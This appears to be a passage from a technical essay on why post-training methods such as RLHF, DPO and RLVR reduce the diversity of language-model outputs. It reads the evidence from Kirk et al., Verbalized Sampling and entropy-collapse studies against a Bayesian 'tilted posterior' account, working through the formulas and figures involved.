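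Kirk and colleagues do not report diversity within prompts for best-of-n, which would test this most directly. Across prompts, best-of-16 with LLaMA was about as varied as the supervised model, or more so, on the first two measures. They conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of variety across prompts after RLHF. This conclusion is fair, but variety fell less across prompts than within them.

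The policies also differ in how far they moved from the supervised model. The axis of the KL plot for the main PPO run goes up to 15, while the KL for best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats. That bound is measured from the supervised model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which Kirk and colleagues used to draw the candidates. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable, so best-of-16 may be more than 1.84 nats from the unmodified supervised model.

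The comparison can be partly reconstructed for the largest OPT model. If a policy always writes the same summary, its KL divergence from the supervised model is minus the logarithm of that summary's probability under the supervised model. This stays within 3.17 nats, the bound for best-of-64, only if that probability is at least 4%. The supervised model's 16 samples shared few word sequences, so most summaries were probably far less likely than that. If so, the RLHF policy must have moved much further from the supervised model than best-of-64 could.

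The extra movement did not produce better summaries. At this size, best-of-64 scored higher than RLHF on a separately trained reward model. With LLaMA and GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 summaries also had a higher win rate against the reference summaries than RLHF summaries did, although RLHF did better than best-of-16 in the instruction task.

The target could still be sharp. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the tilted posterior could put nearly all its probability on one summary per post. If that summary scored high because of errors in the training reward model, a second reward model would rate it lower. The best-of-n data show that RLHF greatly reduced variety for little or no gain in summary quality, but not whether it reduced variety more than conditioning would.

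### Raising the KL coefficient

Changing the penalty coefficient is a better test of the Bayesian account. A larger penalty moves the tilted posterior back towards the supervised model, so it should restore most of the lost variety. But when Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA policies with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, larger coefficients gave less diversity and generally worse summaries.

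Policies near their optimum seem unlikely to behave like this, because the ones that wrote the least varied summaries in the sweep should have written the most varied. The tilted posterior's J is at least as high as the supervised model's, so the coefficient times its KL divergence is at most its gain in mean reward. At a coefficient of 1, a gain of two points allows at most 2 nats, and two points is about the whole height of the scale on which Kirk and colleagues plot mean reward in their main run. Within 2 nats, a policy can write the same summary every time only if the supervised model already wrote it at least about one time in seven.

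Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, got the expected result from the same LLaMA model with a different algorithm. Their method draws a batch of answers from the current policy, takes one fine-tuning step on the answer with the highest reward, and repeats. The loss includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured the similarity between pairs of answers with METEOR, a word-overlap score from machine translation. Without the penalty, the policy reached the highest rewards but wrote very similar answers. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the answers were about as similar to each other as the original model's, and reward was only slightly lower.

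The collapse without a penalty follows from repeating best-of-n. If the policy learned to match the selected outputs fully after each round, two rounds of best-of-16 would be equivalent to best-of-256, and three rounds to best-of-4,096, with a KL divergence of 7.3 nats from the original policy. A single training step moves the policy far less than a full round would, but there is no fixed limit on how far it can move over many steps.

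The two experiments differ in both the algorithm and the direction of the penalty, since Mukobi and colleagues penalise the forward KL from the starting model to the policy, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. PPO may be responsible, because in Mukobi and colleagues' hyperparameter sweeps 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85% of the runs using their own method. Kirk and colleagues had chosen 0.05 as their standard coefficient after early experiments, and a setup that works at 0.05 may train badly at 1.0. The sweep by Kirk and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the trained policies were not tilted posteriors, but weak evidence that KL penalties in general reduce variety.

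### Which stage removes the variety?

Kirk and colleagues measure losses from the supervised model onwards, so they do not show how much variety the original model lost during supervised fine-tuning. This earlier loss once led to a well-known misattribution.

In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much more confident and less varied answers than davinci, an OpenAI base model. The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". After learning from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, the author removed the phrase and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text mentioned RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a similar method with the same human feedback data. The observations about the model's behaviour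 still stood, but they were no longer evidence about reinforcement learning.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. This involves no reinforcement learning, but it is also a form of conditioning. If all the samples came from one model, a perfect fit would reproduce that model conditioned on a high rating. The follow-up found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and in some cases RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. A commenter who had worked with samples had the opposite impression: text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002.

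Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different kinds of author. Hamilton attributes this to overfitting during alignment training. But successive commercial versions can differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of alignment training.

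In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models in a controlled pipeline and measured diversity after each step. They measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of complete outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. One kind of diversity can change without the other, because a model can be uncertain about its next word and still produce texts that all make the same point.

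*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It compares three training routes for Olmo 3, an open model family, across 15 tasks. The Think route starts by training the model to imitate long chains of reasoning, while the Instruct route starts with supervised training on a broad mixture of data. Both then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human or model preferences without a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

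Think lost most of its diversity of meaning in supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct lost most in DPO. RL-Zero kept at least 71% of the base model's diversity, with a median of 94%. In the Think route, the final reinforcement learning stage increased diversity of meaning on most tasks. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* attributes this loss to concentration on the dominant correct strategy. Some of it may have come from discarding wrong answers, which conditioning would also do, but the percentage alone does not measure how much.

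The two routes with the same sequence of stages lost their variety at different points, which the study links to their training data, so no stage is always the main cause. Comparing a finished chat model with the original base model would therefore attribute losses from earlier stages to reinforcement learning. The same caution applies to reasoning models, since *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* finds that pass@k already gets worse during supervised fine-tuning and does not recover with reinforcement learning.

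Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output less varied in two ways. The training examples may be less varied than the base model's output, so even a model that fits them perfectly would lose variety. The model may also fit the examples badly. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that small, curated datasets make models overfit to common patterns and neglect rare ones.

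*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests whether more fine-tuning data corrects a model's diversity. It takes the probability that two model outputs match and subtracts the probability that two samples from the target population match. A positive difference indicates mode collapse, and a negative one means that the model is too varied. More data brought all four tested models closer to the target, which suggests that the mismatch comes from too little data rather than being an unavoidable effect of fine-tuning. But these models learned from examples of the target distribution, whereas the policy in RLHF learns only from its own samples and their scores.

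### Counting only outputs that are good enough

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares models' outputs with their training data and finds that the outputs are less varied, in both harmful and useful ways. A model may write only positive reviews of a book that readers disagreed about, but it may also write efficient code more often.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only differences between outputs that meet a quality standard. They removed the goal from 108 competitive programming problems, leaving a description of the input and a function that the model could complete in any way. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they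 return the same outputs on all the tests, even if their code differs. In its simplest form, "effective semantic diversity" is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

Shypula and colleagues compared base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including Tülu, an openly documented set of post-trained variants. They report differences as effect sizes in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. From the supervised to the reinforcement learning models, diversity of code structure fell by 2.43 and a neural measure of diversity fell by 2.29, but effective semantic diversity rose by 2.49 because validity rose by 3.19.

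They found the same reversal in stories written from 100 creative prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both quality and similarity. Diversity fell by 4.67 when the score ignored quality and rose by 2.76 when it took quality into account. The story result depends more on the judge, whereas programs can be checked mechanically by running them.

In their code experiments, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than supervised ones but repeated themselves more among valid programs. For example, if a supervised model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, all different, and a model trained with reinforcement learning writes 30 valid programs out of 32, of which 20 are different, effective diversity rises from 12/32 to 20/32, although a third of the second model's valid programs are repeats.

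Effective diversity is the useful measure for someone who wants many usable programs from a fixed number of samples, and conditioning on validity would increase it. The Bayesian account concerns diversity among valid programs, because conditioning on validity alone would keep their relative odds the same. Shypula and colleagues found that this diversity fell, so training did more than remove failures. The result may still be consistent with the tilted posterior, because a preference reward can rank one valid program above another, and raters may prefer the more familiar one.

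One version of the score can also partly reflect unreliability rather than a variety of good programs. Shypula and colleagues use a score based on pairs to compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, and it counts a valid program and a failed one as different. A model that writes the same valid program half the time and fails the other half would score about 0.5, while a model that writes that program every time would score 0.

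Taking quality into account would probably reduce some of the diversity losses that Kirk and colleagues measured, since their scores also count a supervised model's varied but poor summaries as diversity. The largest OPT model would still show a loss, because sixteen near-copies of an excellent summary amount to one distinct good output, and the supervised model needs only two good, different summaries among its sixteen to exceed that.

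## When the preference data favour typical text

People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. If raters have this preference, the reward model learns it and gives the base model's common answers higher rewards than equally good rare ones. Conditioning on these rewards makes the common answers even more common. The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured in summaries could therefore occur even if training reached the tilted posterior exactly. Disagreement among raters can also reduce variety, because with a weak KL penalty the model almost always gives the answer that a small majority prefers.

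### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the posterior

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the raters' preference for familiar text typicality bias. They base the idea on findings in psychology: people like things more after repeated exposure, judge easily processed text to be truer and better, and are less critical of what fits their expectations. As a measure of how typical a text is, they use its log-probability under the base model. The reward is then

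r(y) = u(y) + alpha · log b(y),

where u(y) is the true usefulness of the output and alpha is the strength of the bias. In the tilted posterior, the second term becomes exp(alpha · log b(y)/beta), which equals b(y) raised to the power alpha/beta. Multiplying this by the b(y) already in the formula shows that the posterior is proportional to

b(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) · exp(u(y)/beta).

Training therefore raises the base model's odds between two equally useful outputs to the power 1 + alpha/beta. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 when alpha/beta is 1, and 729 to 1 when it is 5. Only the ratio matters, so a slight bias has a large effect if the penalty is weak enough. In the earlier example with three correct answers, the filtered model gave A, B and C in 60%, 30% and 10% of samples. With a typicality bias and alpha/beta = 1, these shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With alpha/beta = 5, A's share is 98%.

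This is consistent with the rule that conditioning preserves the odds between equally rewarded outputs, because the rewards differ even though the outputs are equally useful. Finding collapse among answers of equal quality therefore does not refute the Bayesian account without evidence that the reward model scored them equally. In RLVR, a verifier that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 adds no typicality term.

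### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated alpha from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of alpha was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

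They also examined four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs across the datasets and models. The lowest rates came from human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the kind of data Kirk and colleagues used in their experiments, and the lowest of all, 51.6%, is within sampling error of chance. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the pairs in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so not all of the measured bias comes directly from human psychology. None of these comparisons controls for correctness.

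The HelpSteer result is good evidence that more typical responses get higher ratings, but the estimated alpha can't be used directly in the formula for the posterior, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the regression used the average per token. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for answers of L tokens is 1 + alpha/(beta · L). At alpha = 0.57 and beta = 0.1, the original formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into about 1,570 to 1. For answers of 100 tokens, the corrected exponent is only 1.06, and the odds become 3.2 to 1. Beta would have to fall to 0.001 for the exponent at that length to return to 6.7. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore collapse the diversity of very short answers at ordinary values of beta, but longer answers would need a much weaker penalty.

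Some of the measured bias may also reflect real differences in quality. Responses matched on correctness still differ in other ways, and clear, well-organised writing could be both more probable under a base model and more helpful to a reader.

### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output to another:

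P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

If a fraction p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂ is log(p/(1 − p)). By the odds rule, the tilted posterior's odds of y₁ over y₂ are the base odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/beta). The table gives this factor for three majorities.

| Raters' preference | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
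| 51% to 49% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 60% to 40% | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80% to 20% | 4 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that beta is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At beta = 0.1, if the base model finds two answers equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first, the optimal policy gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

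A beta of 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times, so training has the same effect on the odds as conditioning the base model on unanimous approval from ten independently drawn raters. The probability that all ten choose y₁ is p¹⁰, and the probability that all ten choose y₂ is (1 − p)¹⁰. Even an answer preferred by a large minority of 40% would very seldom be chosen by all ten. At beta = 1, only one rater has to approve, and a base model that gave the two answers equally often would, after training, give them in the same proportions as the raters choose them.

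Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to trivial choices, concluding that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy would use one of them nearly all the time. This is too strong if the rater is truly indifferent, because the base odds then stay the same at any beta. For a preference of 51% to 49%, the conclusion holds at beta = 0.01 but not at 0.1, where the odds change only by a factor of 1.5.

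The KL penalty's entropy bonus is all that keeps the optimal policy from giving a single answer, so attributing the loss of diversity to the penalty can be misleading. The bonus is weak when beta is small, but raising beta also keeps the policy closer to the base model.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want the policy to choose each response as often as raters prefer it. They call it "preference collapse" when the policy practically ignores a minority preference. Because of this tie to the base model, a policy trained with a KL penalty matches the raters, even at beta = 1, only if the base model gave both responses equal probability. For example, if the base model favours y₁ by 9 to 1 and 60% of raters prefer y₂, the optimal policy still favours y₁ by 6 to 1.

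Xiao and colleagues tested how often base models are this unbalanced by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and comparing their probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause the imbalance, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. A base model can spread its probability over millions of answers and still assign one short answer a vastly higher probability than one particular long answer, so the imbalance does not show that the model lacks variety.

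Whether the base model's influence is a bias depends on what the policy is for. It is a bias in a survey of opinion, where how often the base model phrases an answer a certain way is irrelevant. But a policy that writes text needs the base model's probabilities to avoid producing nonsense.

### Giving entropy its own weight

Both groups propose to change the target. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

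E[ r(y) ] + w · H(π) + beta · E[ log b(y) ],

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and w is its weight. The optimum is proportional to b(y)^(beta/w) · exp(r(y)/w). Setting w equal to beta gives ordinary KL-penalised training. A larger w flattens the whole tilted posterior, and at w = 1 a 60/40 preference again multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The base model's odds are flattened too. With beta = 0.1 and w = 1, base odds of 9 to 1 shrink to about 1.25 to 1, so the policy becomes more likely to write text that is very improbable under the base model. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best at intermediate values of w and that quality fell when w was too large. They also point out that favouring the majority can be useful when disagreement is only noise, because it then works like a majority vote. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the study's chat dataset, and much of this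 disagreement may have been random.

In principle, the method could also correct typicality bias. If the reward includes alpha · log b(y), setting w to alpha + beta returns the exponent on b(y) to 1, so equally useful answers keep their base odds.

The usual way to get more variety from a trained model is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution but soon produces garbled words. Slocum and colleagues compared this with Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B, using a version of DPO rather than reinforcement learning. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off in all nine combinations. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10%.

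Xiao and colleagues go further and remove the base model from the objective, leaving only reward plus entropy. The optimum then matches the raters' proportions as the Bradley-Terry model describes them. But this version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. The text's perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Their second version therefore uses the entropy bonus only for answers above a threshold probability under the base model, and a KL penalty for the rest.

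This second version brought the policy's preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, reducing the average KL divergence between the two from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Yet the policy's entropy was lower than after ordinary RLHF in all 18 reported settings, so a policy can represent the raters' preferences more fairly without writing more varied text. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold makes the policy concentrate on answers above it.

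### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Prompting may recover some of the variety without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same joke each time. When they asked once for five jokes and the probability of each, a method they call Verbalized Sampling, they got five different jokes.

They tested it on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as open models. For each of 100 prompts per writing task, they collected 30 responses and scored how much the responses differed in meaning, on a scale up to 100. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). In a separate test, they asked 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", and counted how many of the correct answers appeared in 100 responses. The table compares repeated single requests, a plain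 request for a list, and a request for a list with probabilities.

| Task and measure | Single requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity of meaning | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity of meaning | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity of meaning | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
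| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Questions, share of correct answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

On the questions, 96% of the responses to list requests were correct, compared with 100% for single requests, so errors explain little of the added variety. The variety also helped with training. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned other models on the solutions. Average accuracy on three benchmarks, which was 32.8% before fine-tuning, fell to 30.6% with problems from single requests but rose to 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling.

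These results show that a model can still produce answers that almost never appear in ordinary sampling. Training can concentrate the distribution for "Tell me a joke about coffee" on one joke without removing the others from the network. When the model writes a list, each new joke also depends on the ones before it, and repeating a joke would make the list a poor answer. A low diversity score therefore describes the model's responses to one kind of prompt, and the model may be able to give a much wider range of answers.

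The recovery does not show why the ordinary samples had collapsed. A policy that matched a sharp posterior and a policy that failed to match a broad one could both produce five different jokes when asked for a list. A high diversity score also does not show that the original distribution has returned. A model avoids repeating items within a list, so five jokes from one list may differ more than five independent samples from the base model would.

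Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities can recover the base model's proportions. They assume that the trained model gives only its most probable response to any prompt. Asking for one joke then always yields the same joke, and asking for a plain list yields several jokes without indicating how common each should be. A list with probabilities can give the right proportions. But they prove only that a suitable list exists, not that a trained model will write it. The best evidence that models sometimes do so comes from the question about US states, where Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pre-training text (KL divergence of 0.12).

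### What preference data leave unexplained

Preference data cannot account for all the lost variety, because much of it disappears before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models at each stage of training. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70% of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias or amplified majorities could explain the further halving during DPO, though the scores alone cannot confirm either cause. With Verbalized Sampling, all the trained versions scored about 30, or two-thirds of the base model's score.

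Later work casts doubt on how much the probabilities add. In the writing tasks, the plain list alone had provided 59% to 89% of the gain in diversity of meaning over single requests, although human raters saw little benefit from the list for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it performed about the same as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. In a test with up to 100 answers per question, adding probabilities to the user's prompt raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

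*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Verbalized Sampling, which it uses over several turns to write varied test cases for AI agents that operate computers. Replacing this with a single request for all the cases raised Self-BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap between them, by 0.14. The most capable models benefited most from the method, as Zhang and colleagues also found. However, the comparison changes both the number of turns and the request for probabilities, so it cannot separate their effects.

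Outputs can also become more varied when the prompt stays the same but the model reasons in different languages. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B reasoned in a randomly chosen language for each sample, from a pool of about 100. As the number of samples grew to 200, diversity levelled off much more slowly than when the model always reasoned in the same language.

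Prompting does not recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their pre-trained weights. In all three model families tested, the partly restored models gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the fully trained ones, even when both received the Verbalized Sampling prompt, and most of their answers were still correct. Post-training had therefore made some correct answers harder to reach in ways that this prompt did not undo.

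## Entropy collapse in training on mathematics problems

In RLVR, a program does the scoring, so the typicality bias of human raters cannot narrow the model's output. Policy entropy still falls to near zero in many runs on mathematics problems. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this fall in many models and derives a rule for when entropy rises or falls. Exact conditioning follows the same rule, so falling entropy alone does not show that training has departed from the Bayesian account. The size of the fall and its dependence on technical settings that do not appear in Bayes' rule are better evidence of a departure.

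### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. By default they set the KL coefficient to zero, so the objective had no penalty for moving away from the base model.

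In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, these had reached 94% and 93%, so the remaining two-thirds of training changed very little.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula linked the two quantities in all their runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. As H falls to zero, exp(H) falls to 1 and R rises to b − a. Cui and colleagues interpret this value as a ceiling, because a policy with no entropy left has stopped trying anything new. From the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, and both constants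 changed smoothly with model size.

The close fit does not show that a policy has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off together, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither affected the other. At low entropy, a straight line would also fit almost as well as the exponential, because exp(H) differs from 1 + H by less than 0.1 between 0 and 0.4 nats.

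The ceiling depends on how the model is trained. When Cui and colleagues restricted the updates on a tiny fraction of tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as its plateau under plain GRPO, and the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. They acknowledge that other groups have seen different entropy patterns and that the formula may not be universal. They also attribute the ceiling to the way entropy behaves in language models, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

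### The covariance rule

The rule for changes in entropy depends on an output's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a correct solution has an advantage of 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. GRPO estimates the average reward from a group of samples and divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns these values into 1 and −1.

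Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, z(y) for each output, and that p(y) is proportional to exp(z(y)). A small training step adds d(y) to each logit. The probability of y then changes by approximately

p(y) · (d(y) − E[d]),

where E[d] is the average change over the policy's samples. The changes in probability sum to zero, so to first order entropy changes by minus the sum of each change times log p(y). Substituting the expression above gives

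change in H ≈ −Cov( log p(y), d(y) ).

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when a training step mostly raises the logits of outputs that are already likely, and rises when it mostly raises the logits of unlikely outputs.

The algorithm determines d(y). In the ordinary policy gradient, d(y) is the learning rate times p(y) times the advantage. In the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, the factor p(y) disappears and d(y) is simply the learning rate times the advantage. With learning rate η and advantage A, the natural version of the rule is

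change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log p(y), A(y) ).

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, describe the same effects for single tokens. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it.

Cui and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one output. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, starting high early in training and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the steady fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely responses are usually right.

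Later tests found that the covariance predicts individual changes in entropy much less well than it explains their general direction. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found generally small rank correlations in five training set-ups. Hao and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.05 in three Qwen models, while their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy at each token's position, reached about 0.4. They had reason to favour their own estimate, but their low figures for the covariance agree with Jin and colleagues' results. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the mismatch, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and training uses AdamW, which rescales them. A network also shares its parameters between prompts, so a step that changes the logits for one prompt changes them for others.

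### The posterior obeys the same rule

Write λ for 1/beta, so that the tilted posterior is proportional to b(y) · exp(λ · r(y)). Weakening the penalty a little raises λ by a small amount, which adds that amount times r(y) to the logit of each output. Using this as d(y) in the general rule gives

dH/dλ = −Cov( log p(y), r(y) ).

For a given prompt, advantage and reward differ only by a constant, which does not affect a covariance. So entropy changes along the series of tilted posteriors exactly as it does under the natural policy gradient.

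The two follow the same path. Taking k natural-gradient steps from the base model adds ηkr to each logit, where η is the learning rate and r is the output's reward, apart from a constant that normalisation removes. This gives the tilted posterior with λ = ηk. An idealised run with no KL penalty, exact advantages and a separate logit for each output would therefore pass through the tilted posteriors as though beta were shrinking, and approach the filtered model. It would approach that endpoint because of its starting point and update rule, since the objective alone does not favour it. The ordinary policy gradient leaves the path because its extra factor p(y) raises common correct answers faster than rare ones with the same reward.

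With 0/1 rewards the formula becomes simpler. Let q be the current probability of a correct output, and let S be the average of −log p(y), which measures how improbable a group of outputs is. Then

dH/dλ = q(1 − q) · (S for correct outputs − S for wrong outputs).

Conditioning therefore lowers entropy when correct outputs are on average more probable than wrong ones, and raises it when they are less probable. In the earlier example with correct answers A, B and C, entropy first rises because S starts at 1.59 for the correct answers and 0.69 for the single wrong output. Entropy peaks at 1.24 nats when beta is about 1.1, then falls to the filtered model's 0.90.

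On mathematics problems, language models tend to give their correct solutions higher probability, so exact conditioning would also make entropy fall. The fall would slow as the accuracy q approached 1, because q(1 − q) would shrink. Cui and colleagues would therefore have seen a positive covariance, a steep early drop and a long flat stretch even if training had followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

The two accounts differ on where the curve ends. On a training problem that the base model sometimes solves, conditioning leads to full accuracy with some entropy left over. The fitted formula leads to zero entropy, usually with some problems still unsolved. But R measures accuracy on held-out problems, for which conditioning on the training problems makes no exact prediction, so the ceiling alone can't show which account is right.

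### How far conditioning can lower entropy

If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, conditioning on correctness can make each correct solution at most ten times as probable, whatever the value of beta. The −log p of an entire solution can therefore fall by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

A reduction of 2.3 nats is tiny when spread over hundreds of tokens. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, again without a KL penalty. Policy entropy before training was 0.366 nats per token, so a 500-token solution with that average would have a total of 183 nats. Conditioning on correctness would reduce the total to about 181 nats, or 0.361 nats per token. In one standard configuration, the trained model ended at 0.018 nats per token, which would total 9 nats over 500 tokens.

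This comparison assumes that the base model's correct solutions are about as unpredictable as its average response. They are probably more predictable, since Jin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct responses higher probabilities even before training. Dropping the wrong responses would then lower entropy by more than the calculation suggests. But this would explain the whole fall in entropy only if the correct solutions had been almost deterministic from the start.

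The wrong responses provide a check that does not depend on this assumption. In a tilted posterior, all wrong outputs lose probability by the same factor, so the average log-probability of a model's wrong responses should go down slightly. Jin and colleagues found that it went up. GRPO made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect responses, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed. The trained model gets different problems wrong, which could affect the average, but its remaining mistakes presumably come from harder problems, where its confidence should be lower.

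Entropy also fell on text that earned no reward. Jin and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty on the prompts themselves and found that it had fallen for competition problems and, to a lesser extent, for instruction-following prompts unrelated to the training data. Conditioning the responses to one set of problems would not change the model's uncertainty on any of these prompts. Some of the lost entropy therefore looks like a general increase in confidence that spread through the shared parameters.

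### Clipping and other settings

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, so the later updates are "off-policy". PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far these updates can move the policy. They compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the batch was generated. Once this ratio exceeds 1.2 for a token with positive advantage, or drops below 0.8 for one with negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the update.

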